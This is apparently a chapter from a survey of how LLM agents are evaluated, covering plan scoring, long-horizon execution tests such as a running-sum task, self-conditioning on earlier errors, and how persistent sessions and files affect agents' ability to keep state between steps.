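Most tasks have more than one good plan, and some plans differ only in order, as when an agent gets Hill's mean before Harbour's. *RobustFlow* (2025), which tests whether a workflow stays the same when someone rewords the request, compares a plan with every valid order of the reference and keeps the best match. It also lets a direct dependency match an indirect one. In the reference graph, the report depends on each mean through the table, so Plan B's direct arrows count as correct. Plan B then has six of the reference's seven direct or indirect dependencies and no others, so its graph score rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

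These rules don't help with a plan that uses different steps, such as downloading a ready-made monthly summary. *FlowMind* (2026) checks whether a workflow behaves like a single ideal workflow by comparing the action each takes in every state and under every condition. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for older people, collects several human demonstrations of each task and merges them into one graph. It accepts any action the graph contains for the current screen, so an agent can switch from one person's route to another's. It still rejects a good route that includes a step none of the demonstrators took.

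A model judge can in principle accept any plan that works. APB's judge is instructed to treat the reference as one possible solution, and Sun and colleagues checked how well it does so. Among plans that people had marked correct, the judge rejected 4 of the 54 that differed from the reference and 4 of the 213 that followed it. The reference therefore biases the judge somewhat against original solutions, although 54 plans are too few for a precise estimate. Removing the reference isn't a good remedy, because doing so lowered the judge's overall agreement with people on 720 samples from 92.2% to 80.8%.

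The judge also gave 10 of the 12 models higher scores than people did, by up to 8.3 points, and gave GPT-5 slightly lower ones. Differences of a few points between models in APB are therefore not meaningful.

### Planning when the tools are unknown

An agent can't write a full plan in advance if it doesn't know which tools exist. *PlanBench-XL* tests agents in this situation with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to search for. On each turn, it searches for tools, calls one it has found, or gives its final answer. It can search forwards, for tools that use the information it already has, or backwards, for tools that produce the information it needs. For example, one tool takes the names of a product and a store and returns whether the product is in stock. The shortest solutions need five to nine calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

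In *PlanBench-XL*, every tool has declared input and output types, so a program can list the call sequences that solve a task. A call counts as progress if it produces a new value needed in at least one of those sequences, so plans are not scored against a single reference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the ten models tested (77.1%), followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (63.1%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (52.2%) and GPT-5.4 (51.9%). GPT-5.4 Mini's score of 3.1% is weak evidence about its planning, because 51.7% of its tool calls were invalid. Some had mismatched arguments, for example, and others called tools it hadn't yet retrieved.

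In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a call that was on no valid path, and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have advanced the task in 78.0% of the cases where it made an unproductive call in a failed run, so poor searching was usually not the cause. The agent tended to choose from its most recent search results, while the useful tool was often in earlier ones. It may have lost track of that tool or failed to see its value, so persistence and planning are hard to separate here. After an agent had gone off course, a useful tool reappeared in its recent results in 42.5% of cases, and the agent often still didn't choose it, so memory is at most part of the explanation.

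*PlanBench-XL* can also block tools while leaving at least one solution open. A replacement tool may return an error message, silently return a wrong value, or do a related but different job. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to about 30% when only one path remained, and to 11.4% when that path was the longest one available. The drop from about 30% to 11.4% is better evidence of a planning weakness, because both conditions leave a single path and differ mainly in its length. However, a longer path gives the agent more chances to make an execution error.

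Silent failures did the most damage in all four models tested with blocking. In an example from *PlanBench-XL*, a tool returns "tuna" as the status of a refund. When all three kinds of replacement were present, agents that had called a silently failing tool used its corrupted value in a later call 42.2% of the time. The share was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. No agent reused an error message in a later call. An agent that passes on "tuna" hasn't noticed the failure, so it has no reason to replan. Accuracy under silent failures therefore measures how well agents notice failures as much as how well they replan.

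### What a low plan score means

A low APB score in the whole-plan mode is weaker evidence of an intrinsic planning deficit than Sun and colleagues take it to be. In this mode, a model has to choose every step before it sees any results, and few agents work that way. Usually, a model that doesn't know how the weather service formats its readings can fetch one station's readings and look. GPT-4o wrote a correct whole plan for 27.7% of the 300 shared tasks but chose a correct next step in 73.7%, so its whole-plan score alone would give a poor idea of how it acts with feedback.

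Some of the deficit also disappears when the model can revise its work. InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, wrote correct whole plans for 22.0% of a sample of tasks. When it was given the six error types and reviewed its plans once, its score rose to 51.3%. A general request to check the plan raised the score only to 28.7%. The model could evidently produce many of the better plans, but it needed to know which errors to look for. Its first score is therefore low partly because it didn't check its plans or didn't know how they would be graded, as well as because it lacked planning ability.

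A high next-step score can be just as misleading, because the model is given a correct beginning to continue from. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that beginning matters. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a network of linked facts, which always contained a path to the answer. The agent either took the next step that looked best, kept several promising paths open, or simulated where each step would lead. Simulating gave the best results on questions that needed many steps, mainly because the other two methods often chose an attractive first step that did not lead to the answer. The three methods did equally well when made to take a correct first step, and all failed when made to take a bad one.

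APB's next-step cases resemble the condition with the forced correct start. A model that would have started wrong is given the correct start, so its score may show little of that weakness. The fairest comparison would have the same model write a whole plan, then revise the remaining steps after each real tool result, with one grading standard for both. Mistakes that persist when the model has all the information it needs are much better evidence of bad planning than mistakes that disappear after a tool result, which were due to missing information.

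## Supplying the plan and measuring the execution

An evaluator can measure execution by giving the agent a correct plan, because any failure then cannot be due to planning. Each step is also made easy, so that the main difficulty is the number of steps. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a test of this kind, in which the model only has to keep a running sum.

### A running sum over many turns

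The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a random whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, adds their values to its running total and replies with the new total. The words serve as the plan, because they determine what to look up and when, and the dictionary supplies all the outside knowledge. The model still has to find each value, add it, and carry the total forward in its context.

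Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, and the model gets one word per turn and replies with the running total. Starting from 0, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. A model that replies 88, 67 and 3 has made only one mistake, subtracting 21 instead of 31 on the second turn. Its third reply is wrong only because it correctly subtracts 64 from the wrong total of 67.

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if the total was already wrong, so this run counts as correct at steps one and three. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step, so the same run counts as a failure from step two onwards. It would still count as a failure if the model corrected the total to −7 on the third turn. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

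Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models generally stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

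The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to their previous total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. The difficulty seems to come from keeping the total up to date while also looking up values. That total is a derived variable held in the context, so this test of execution also measures a simple form of state persistence.

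### How step accuracy limits the length of a task

The product rule for whole tasks, which assumes constant, independent errors and no corrections, also gives the horizon length. To find the horizon *H* for a step accuracy *p* and a required success rate *s*, set

*p*<sup>*H*</sup> = *s*,

take logarithms of both sides to get *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, and divide:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *s* = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99, as before, and −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693 steps, for *p* = 0.999. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points in step accuracy therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A higher required success rate shortens the horizon. A model with 99% step accuracy can manage only about 22 steps if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

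Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen during the run, although the formula assumes it stays constant. The model was nearly perfect on the first step, but at a constant accuracy it would have dropped to 50% by turn 15 only if it got at most about 95.5% of its steps right. Sinha and colleagues also found that the accuracy of individual turns declined as the runs went on.

### Why accuracy falls during a run

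The decline has two plausible causes, the growing length of the context and the accumulation of the model's own mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply is correct, the drop is due to the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the mistakes, because the length stays the same.

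Both effects appeared. The first largely disappeared in larger models, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

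Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn afresh. Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled up the context. Deleting all but the latest turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent on the weather task that kept only its latest result would lose the Harbour mean.

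Earlier mistakes can still mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a failed solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. Average accuracy over four sets of competition maths problems fell from 51% to 18% for gpt-oss-20b and from 52% to 36% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three percentage points. Open models still did worse on most tasks even when told that the solution was wrong. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than an old total, because it suggests a method as well as an answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a cruder kind of copying in seven open models on multiple-choice questions. The more wrong answers the context contained, the more they influenced the models, even when the researchers had picked those answers at random.

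The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure in agents that act in an environment. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start, and reading a description of the run can't rule that out.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They stopped Qwen3-8B partway through a task, inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages into its history, and let it continue. The insertions left the simulated house unchanged but lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, so only 1.9 to 3.8 of those points came from the errors themselves.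 In ordinary runs, the model succeeded in 40.1% of those without errors and 6.7% of those where failures took up at least 40% of the history. Much of that gap probably exists because hard tasks cause both errors and failure, although the test inserted at most three errors and so didn't measure the effect of a much larger number.

A harness can safely remove mistakes from the history in the running-sum test, where the history is the only place the total exists, but not when the agent has already changed something outside its context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 take over tasks in which another model had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the earlier model had entered the right value, but left the wrong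 one in the grid, the share of the next few entries that were correct fell from 50% to 44%. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

### How many steps fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Models that reasoned first did far better:

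| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If we treat each word as one step, we can use the horizon formula to convert these lengths into error rates. GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in about 1,940. Their step accuracies would differ by only 0.04 percentage points, which no ordinary single-step benchmark could detect. The conversion is rough because a model that reasons in writing can correct itself before it answers.

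The lengths also depend on the form of the test. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, whereas a step in a real workflow often needs the result of an earlier one. When Sinha and colleagues split the same number of steps into turns of different sizes, the best split varied between models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very short or very long ones. A horizon measured in one long turn is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a task with hundreds of short ones.

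All four models in the table date from 2025 and now have successors. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested some later models, though only open ones, on a different task with a supplied plan. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, written procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, such as "add S1 and S2 to get S3". Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each lost more than 55 points, so the decline affected large models too.

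The horizon formula does not apply to these averages. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate a model would complete 95 steps only about once in 7,000 attempts, whereas the measured average is one in five. The average falls more slowly because it combines easy additions with hard divisions, and weak models that fail early with strong ones that keep succeeding. A horizon is therefore meaningful only for one model on one kind of task.

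Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values the models wrote down. In the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest. The first error was most often an arithmetic mistake, but the share of first errors in which the model used the wrong earlier value or skipped a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy was about 24 points lower when a step could require a value from up to seven steps back than when the model needed only the latest one. As in the running-sum test, some of the apparent failure to execute comes from losing track of earlier results.

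Final answers were an incomplete measure of execution. Seven of the ten models gave a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step on 12% to 20% of the problems. On the longest procedures, 43% of the incorrect responses contained no readable answer, so accuracy alone would not distinguish miscalculating from failing to finish.

### Whether agents carry out their own plans

An agent that writes its own plan may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied this in September 2026 with three models and four ways of planning:

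| Planning mode | How the agent works | Example on the weather task |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes every step in advance and never changes them | Fetch, average, save, rank, report |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, then revises the rest if necessary | Add a unit conversion after seeing Airport's readings |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers | One worker for each station and one for the report |
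| Search | Writes several plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model judge pick the best run | Try both the live feed and an archive |

In one condition, the agent chose a planning mode and wrote a plan, which the harness added to the context of an ordinary ReAct agent. A ReAct agent works in a loop: it reasons, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. Nothing in this loop forces the agent to follow the plan. In another condition, a matched executor, which is a program built for one planning mode, controlled the run and handed out steps or subgoals as that mode requires. The baseline was a ReAct agent without a declared plan.

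A rule-based checker compared the ReAct agents' actions with their plans. It counted a plan as followed if all its steps appeared in the declared order, with or without extra actions in between. The agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web (web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

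DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, it followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable, since a longer plan has more steps to miss. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people who judged the same 100 runs agreed on only 71, and the checker agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other.

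The matched executors raised success rates, though by very different amounts. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| ReAct with its plan in the context | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 44.2% |
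| Search executor | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Executor for the mode the model chose | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Three ReAct runs without a plan, best one picked by a judge | 52.6% | 41.0% |

Oota and colleagues emphasise the increases from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In each case, the lower figure is for a plan in the context and the higher figure is for the most successful executor on that benchmark, which an evaluator can identify only after trying all four. When the model chose the mode itself, it reached 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Its choices suited individual tasks no better than the same mix of modes assigned at random.

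Part of the Search result comes from extra attempts, because the agent ran more than three plans per ALFWorld task on average, but extra attempts cannot explain most of it. When a judge picked among three ordinary ReAct runs, the success rate was 52.6%, and at least one of the three runs succeeded on 60.0% of tasks. The Hierarchical executor reached 84.0% without restarting the task. The evidence for matched execution is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where three ReAct runs and a judge came within about three points of the best executor.

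Even on ALFWorld, the gain may have causes other than better execution. Each executor wrote its own plan in its own format, and the Sequential executor could revise its plan along the way. Isolating execution would require giving the same written plan to a ReAct agent and a matched executor. The Predefined executor comes closest to this, with one fixed plan and no revisions, and it beat a ReAct agent that had a plan by only 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the remaining gain may therefore come from replanning, dividing up the work, or trying several plans.

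The quality of the written plans does not explain the gain either. On ALFWorld, a model judge gave the plans in the ReAct agent's context an average of 2.84 out of 3 and the Search plans 2.53, although Search succeeded almost twice as often. Within each condition, plan grades were almost uncorrelated with success.

### When the supplied plan is not the only correct one

A test that supplies the plan cannot show whether the model could have made the plan, or whether it would notice that the plan had stopped working. In the running-sum test, the listed words are always the right ones, but in the weather task, the Airport feed may move to a new address after the plan is written. An agent that follows the plan exactly then fails, while one that departs from it may succeed.

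Sinha and colleagues point out that real tasks may also have several correct plans. In the running-sum test, a model that adds the wrong words will almost certainly get the wrong total, so checking the total also checks whether the model followed the plan. But in the weather task, an agent can fetch the stations in a different order, or rank them without using the saved table, and still send a correct report.

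If the evaluator scores how closely the agent followed the plan, this agent has made an execution error. If the evaluator scores only the report, this agent succeeds, and so does an agent that ignored the plan and devised a better one. The score then depends on planning again, which supplying the plan was meant to prevent.

It helps to record separately whether the agent followed the plan, allowing for harmless changes of order, and whether it succeeded. If the agent followed a plan known to work and all its tools worked, but it still failed, the evaluator can attribute the failure to execution, which includes losing an earlier result. If it departed from the plan and succeeded, it found another valid route or repaired its own mistake. If it departed from the plan and failed, the run is hardest to interpret, because the agent may have chosen a bad route or carried out a good one badly.

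## Variables and files that must last between steps

An agent with a correct plan can still fail because it lost an earlier result. An evaluator can test for this by varying whether the agent keeps its results in the context, in a program's variables or in files.

### One variable under three interfaces

On the weather task, the agent has to keep the Airport mean, 17, after computing it until it saves the table. With separate tool calls, the mean exists only as text in the context, so the model may miscopy it into the save call or lose it when the harness compacts the context.

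Under another interface, the model writes programs that call the tools, and the harness runs each program in a new environment. Later lines of the same program can use the variable airport_mean, so a single program can do the whole task without carrying values between steps. But the variable disappears when the program ends, and if the agent saves the table in a second program that uses airport_mean, Python stops with a NameError because the name is undefined. To prevent this, the first program has to print the 17, so that the model can copy it into the second, or save it to a file that outlasts the environment. Otherwise the agent has to fetch the readings again.

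A persistent session works like a notebook, in which people run short pieces of code, called cells, one after another. The cells share variables, so if one cell defines airport_mean, later cells can use it.

The interfaces also differ in what survives an error. Suppose the agent's code computes the Airport mean, then the Hill mean, and then fails to save the table. With separate tool calls, only the save fails, and both means are still in the context. A fresh program loses both unless it has already printed or saved them. In the persistent session used in *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), code runs statement by statement, so both variables remain and the next cell only has to repeat the save. But if a single statement builds a list of all three means and fails on Hill, the list is never created, and the other two means are lost even if the code had already computed them.

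Effects outside the program persist under every interface. If the code sent a message before the error, rerunning all of it sends the message a second time. A persistent variable can also become out of date. If the weather service corrects the Airport readings and the agent fetches them again, airport_mean keeps its old value until the agent recomputes it.

### PTC-Bench

Mao and colleagues compared the three interfaces on PTC-Bench, a set of 240 tasks published in November 2026. PTC stands for programmatic tool calling, in which the model's code calls the tools. I-PTC is an interactive version with a persistent session. The tasks use ten simulated services, including calendars, maps, grocery delivery and payments, which always respond the same way to the same sequence of calls.

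Each of the 100 main tasks is a single request, such as buying everything on a shopping list with gift cards from several stores while spending as little cash as possible. These tasks take a median of 51 API calls. In the 70 follow-up tasks, a second request builds on the first. For example, the agent finds times when four people can meet, then has to say which extra times become available if one of them drops out. Only the second answer counts. In the 70 error-recovery tasks, a service returns an internal error at a chosen call and works again when the agent repeats the call.

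Each task has its own checking program. It compares the agent's answer with the correct one and, where the task changes something such as a calendar, also checks the final state of the simulated services. It ignores the agent's code and calls, so a method earns no credit unless it leads to the right result. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Separate tool calls | Fresh programs | I-PTC |
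|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1% | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.9% | 37.3% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.5% | 75.3% | 71.8% |
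| Kimi K2.5 | 28.1% | 75.5% | 78.9% |

For every model, the largest gain came from replacing separate tool calls with programs that keep nothing in memory after they finish. A program helps because it can make dozens of calls in a loop and hold the results in variables while it runs. Being able to do calculations in code was not enough, as GPT-5.4 scored only 17.6% when the code it ran had no access to the tools.

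GPT-5.4's 18.6% is also poor evidence that it loses values in its context. It made about 31 API calls per task with separate calls, compared with 83 when it wrote fresh programs. Mao and colleagues attribute the low number to stopping early. The GPT models also ran without reasoning, because the API used for these tests did not allow it alongside tools.

Moving from fresh programs to I-PTC raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of three. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.3 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost 3.5, both clearly more than the variation between their runs.

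Mao and colleagues also give results by task set for three models. Each cell shows the change from fresh programs to I-PTC:

| Model | Main | Follow-up | Error-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% → 71.0% | 78.1% → 87.1% | 78.0% → 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% → 59.7% | 69.0% → 77.1% | 61.3% → 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1% → 62.0% | 77.1% → 78.6% | 75.6% → 82.4% |

The paper concludes that a persistent session helps most with follow-ups and error recovery, but only Flash-Lite's results clearly show this pattern. GPT-5.4 gained 8.7 points on the main tasks, 9.0 on the follow-ups and 7.7 on error recovery. If the gains came mainly from keeping variables between steps, GPT-5.4 should have improved much more on the follow-ups than on the main tasks.

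The number of API calls gives better evidence that agents reused data they already had. The three models made 27 to 31 calls to answer the follow-up request with fresh programs, and 4 to 8 with I-PTC. Success rates changed much less, probably because an agent that had lost its data could fetch it again. PTC-Bench is therefore better at measuring how many extra calls agents make in repeated work after losing state than at showing whether they can manage without that state.

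### How much of the gain comes from persistence

I-PTC differs from fresh programs in two ways besides its session. The context initially lists only service names, and the agent looks up a function's details when it needs them. After every ten tasks, another agent turns the errors so far into short corrections to the documentation, which later tasks can use. The lookups are unrelated to keeping variables, and the corrections carry information between tasks rather than between steps.

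Fortunately, Mao and colleagues also tested each combination of these additions with and without a persistent session. The changes below are due to persistence alone:

| Additions in both conditions | GPT-5.4 mini, fresh → persistent | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fresh → persistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% → 61.3% | 71.3% → 71.9% |
| Lookups | 65.8% → 68.1% | 70.1% → 72.8% |
| Corrections | 57.2% → 62.9% | 66.8% → 70.1% |
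| Lookups and corrections | 64.7% → 68.0% | 70.7% → 72.8% |

Persistence added between 0.6 and 5.7 points, or 2.8 on average. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all eight are positive, so persistence probably has a small real benefit. For GPT-5.4 mini, lookups added about 7 points whether or not the session was persistent, so they account for more of that model's 8.9-point gain from I-PTC than persistence does.

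For Qwen3.5-397B, a persistent session without the additions raised the score from 75.3% to 77.8%, whereas the full I-PTC interface lowered it to 71.8%. The additions, rather than persistence, probably caused the loss. There is no such comparison for the Claude models, so we can't tell whether persistence itself lowered Sonnet's score. Across eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, the effect of persistence alone ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.3.

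The agents did use the session. When Mao and colleagues reran each of GPT-5.4's cells in an empty session, 61% failed because something from an earlier cell was missing. Some of those cells may have needed only a function or an imported library, so the 61% overstates how often the agent reused derived variables. A persistent session without the additions also reduced API calls by 19% to 40% in the three models measured, so its main benefit was to spare agents repeated work.

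### Many variables and many turns

Ran and colleagues varied the number of values an agent has to keep, which PTC-Bench doesn't control. They tested CaveAgent, their agent with a persistent Python session, with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 variables to manage and ran 15 checks at each level. After the agent had acted, a program read the variables directly from the session and compared them with the correct values, so the agent got no credit for merely describing a variable plausibly.

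DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed every check. Qwen3-Coder, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, passed 80% of them with 15 and 20 variables but 100% with 25, so its errors do not seem to come from the number of variables.

Long conversations distinguished between the models better. Ran and colleagues wrote two 40-turn scenarios, one about home devices and one about a financial account, and split each across two conversations.

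| Model | Home, 40 turns | Finance, 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77.5% | 85.0% |

The session keeps a variable until the code changes or deletes it, so these errors most likely arose when a model updated a value wrongly or not at all. Every test condition used a persistent session, so the results show that capable models can work this way, but not that persistence is why they succeed.

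A separate test by Ran and colleagues compares interfaces on linked tasks about devices, finance and online shopping. One agent used separate tool calls, one kept variables in a session, and one ran shell commands, with instructions to save its results in files:

| Model | Separate tool calls | Files | Persistent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88% | 96% | 96% |
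| Qwen3-Coder | 48% | 62% | 83% |

Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. Qwen3-Coder had a larger gain, 35 points, when it moved from separate calls to variables, but this gain reflects both persistence and the ability to write code. The label "files" is misleading for Gemini, which wrote a file in only 8% of its shell commands. In 67% of them, it put several tool calls into one program and so had less need to save anything. An evaluator testing the use of saved files has to check that the agent saved some.

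### State inside a running process

An agent can write the Airport mean to a file, but it can't easily save a debugger paused partway through a program, because the debugger's state exists only while its process runs. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested such cases on an open-source system that runs an agent's tools on local or remote machines.

Fixed scripts issued the commands in these trials, with no language model involved, so a failure could not come from a model's poor choice. When each step was a separate call without a persistent terminal, the scripts failed all 4 trials of every task whose state was held inside a process. These tasks included an interactive interpreter, a debugger, an open database session, and a working directory and environment settings that had to carry over to the next command. The scripts passed every task whose state could go into a file,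 a database or a server listening on a network port. The trials were few, but they show that some tasks could not be done through this interface, however good the model.

Two of the failures produced no error message. In one, the script changed the working directory in one call and saved a file in the next, but the second call started in the default directory and saved the file there. In the other, a setting from the previous call was missing, and the script wrote an empty file. On the weather task, the agent could change to a folder for today's reports and save means.csv in the next call. The save would appear to succeed, but a later step might look in that folder and find yesterday's means.csv instead of today's.

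Agents with a persistent terminal completed the tasks that depended on a process, but such a terminal can confuse them in a different way. In all eight trials on one chain of nested logins, the agent wrote its file on the wrong machine. The file had the right contents, and the terminal showed the expected text and a normal prompt, so only a check from outside the terminal revealed the mistake.

An agent that can write all its commands in advance doesn't need state to persist between steps. One sequence of debugger commands took 29 milliseconds as a single script and 573 milliseconds in a persistent terminal. The terminal matters when the next command depends on what the agent has just seen, as it usually does in debugging.

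### Saved files after the context is cleared

A file helps only if the agent writes the right information, finds the file later, reads the right version and uses what it says. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of assistants in long conversations, separately measures failures to write, read and use information. It found that writing and reading failures both increased as conversations grew longer. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar sequence of steps and warns that higher success does not show that any particular retrieved record caused the improvement.

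In an experiment in *Memory in the Loop* (2026), agents with a very short context had to include five facts in a reply, and they could save and recall the facts with a memory tool. The store never lost a fact, yet replies contained an average of only 3.6 to 4.8 of the five. The agents could not see what they had already saved, so they saved some facts up to four times. They then read the store only once, and the tool returned only eight entries, so duplicates took the place of some facts. Every fact the tool returned reached the reply, so the losses came from the combination of duplicate writes and a single, limited read.

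An agent can also rely on an outdated copy of information that is stored correctly. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. The threshold then changes to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When someone asks about an order of 60, the agent answers that it doesn't qualify, because the old value is still in its context. The agent has to reread the file to get this right, and saving the file more carefully would not help because the file is already correct.

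To test files alone, the evaluator has to remove the context. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a protocol for this. Each run begins with a clean copy of the same workspace. The agent has a five-turn conversation, during which it may save files. The harness then records the files and clears the context. Next, the agent gets three follow-up questions in a new conversation with access to the same workspace. Afterwards, the harness restores the clean copy so that nothing carries over into the next run.

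On the weather task, an evaluator could also check whether the agent uses the file. After clearing the context, the harness changes the Airport mean in means.csv from 17 to 27. If the report then gives 27, the number came from the file. If it gives 17, the agent probably fetched the readings again. Leaving yesterday's table next to today's would test whether the agent picks the right version.

Some training environments now clear the agent's context too. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent that is running out of context must write a file describing the state of its task. The harness then clears the context and supplies only the path to that file. On 640 test tasks in shopping, coding, machine-learning research, office work and website design, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 45.3% and the larger Qwen3.8-27B in 76.0%. Training the small model with token-by-token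 scores from the large one raised its success rate to 64.6%. The way the files worked did not change, so the improvement came from the model. However, some of it may have come from better task actions rather than better use of files, because the training covered both.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran a controlled comparison that comes closer to isolating the loss of context. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B while it was fixing software bugs, froze the files and gave them to a new agent. The new agent received only the files and the original task, or also the first agent's full history or notes about it. When the new agent is the same Qwen model, having only the files is much like having its context cleared. The 75 tasks produced 181 interruption points, and each new agent continued from all of them. The table gives the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number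 of actions and tool results:

| New agent | Files only | Files and summary notes | Files and full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% (99) | 51.4% (53) | 52.5% (41) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% (49) | 44.2% (33) | 49.2% (21) |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3% (175) | 43.6% (123) | 49.2% (73) |

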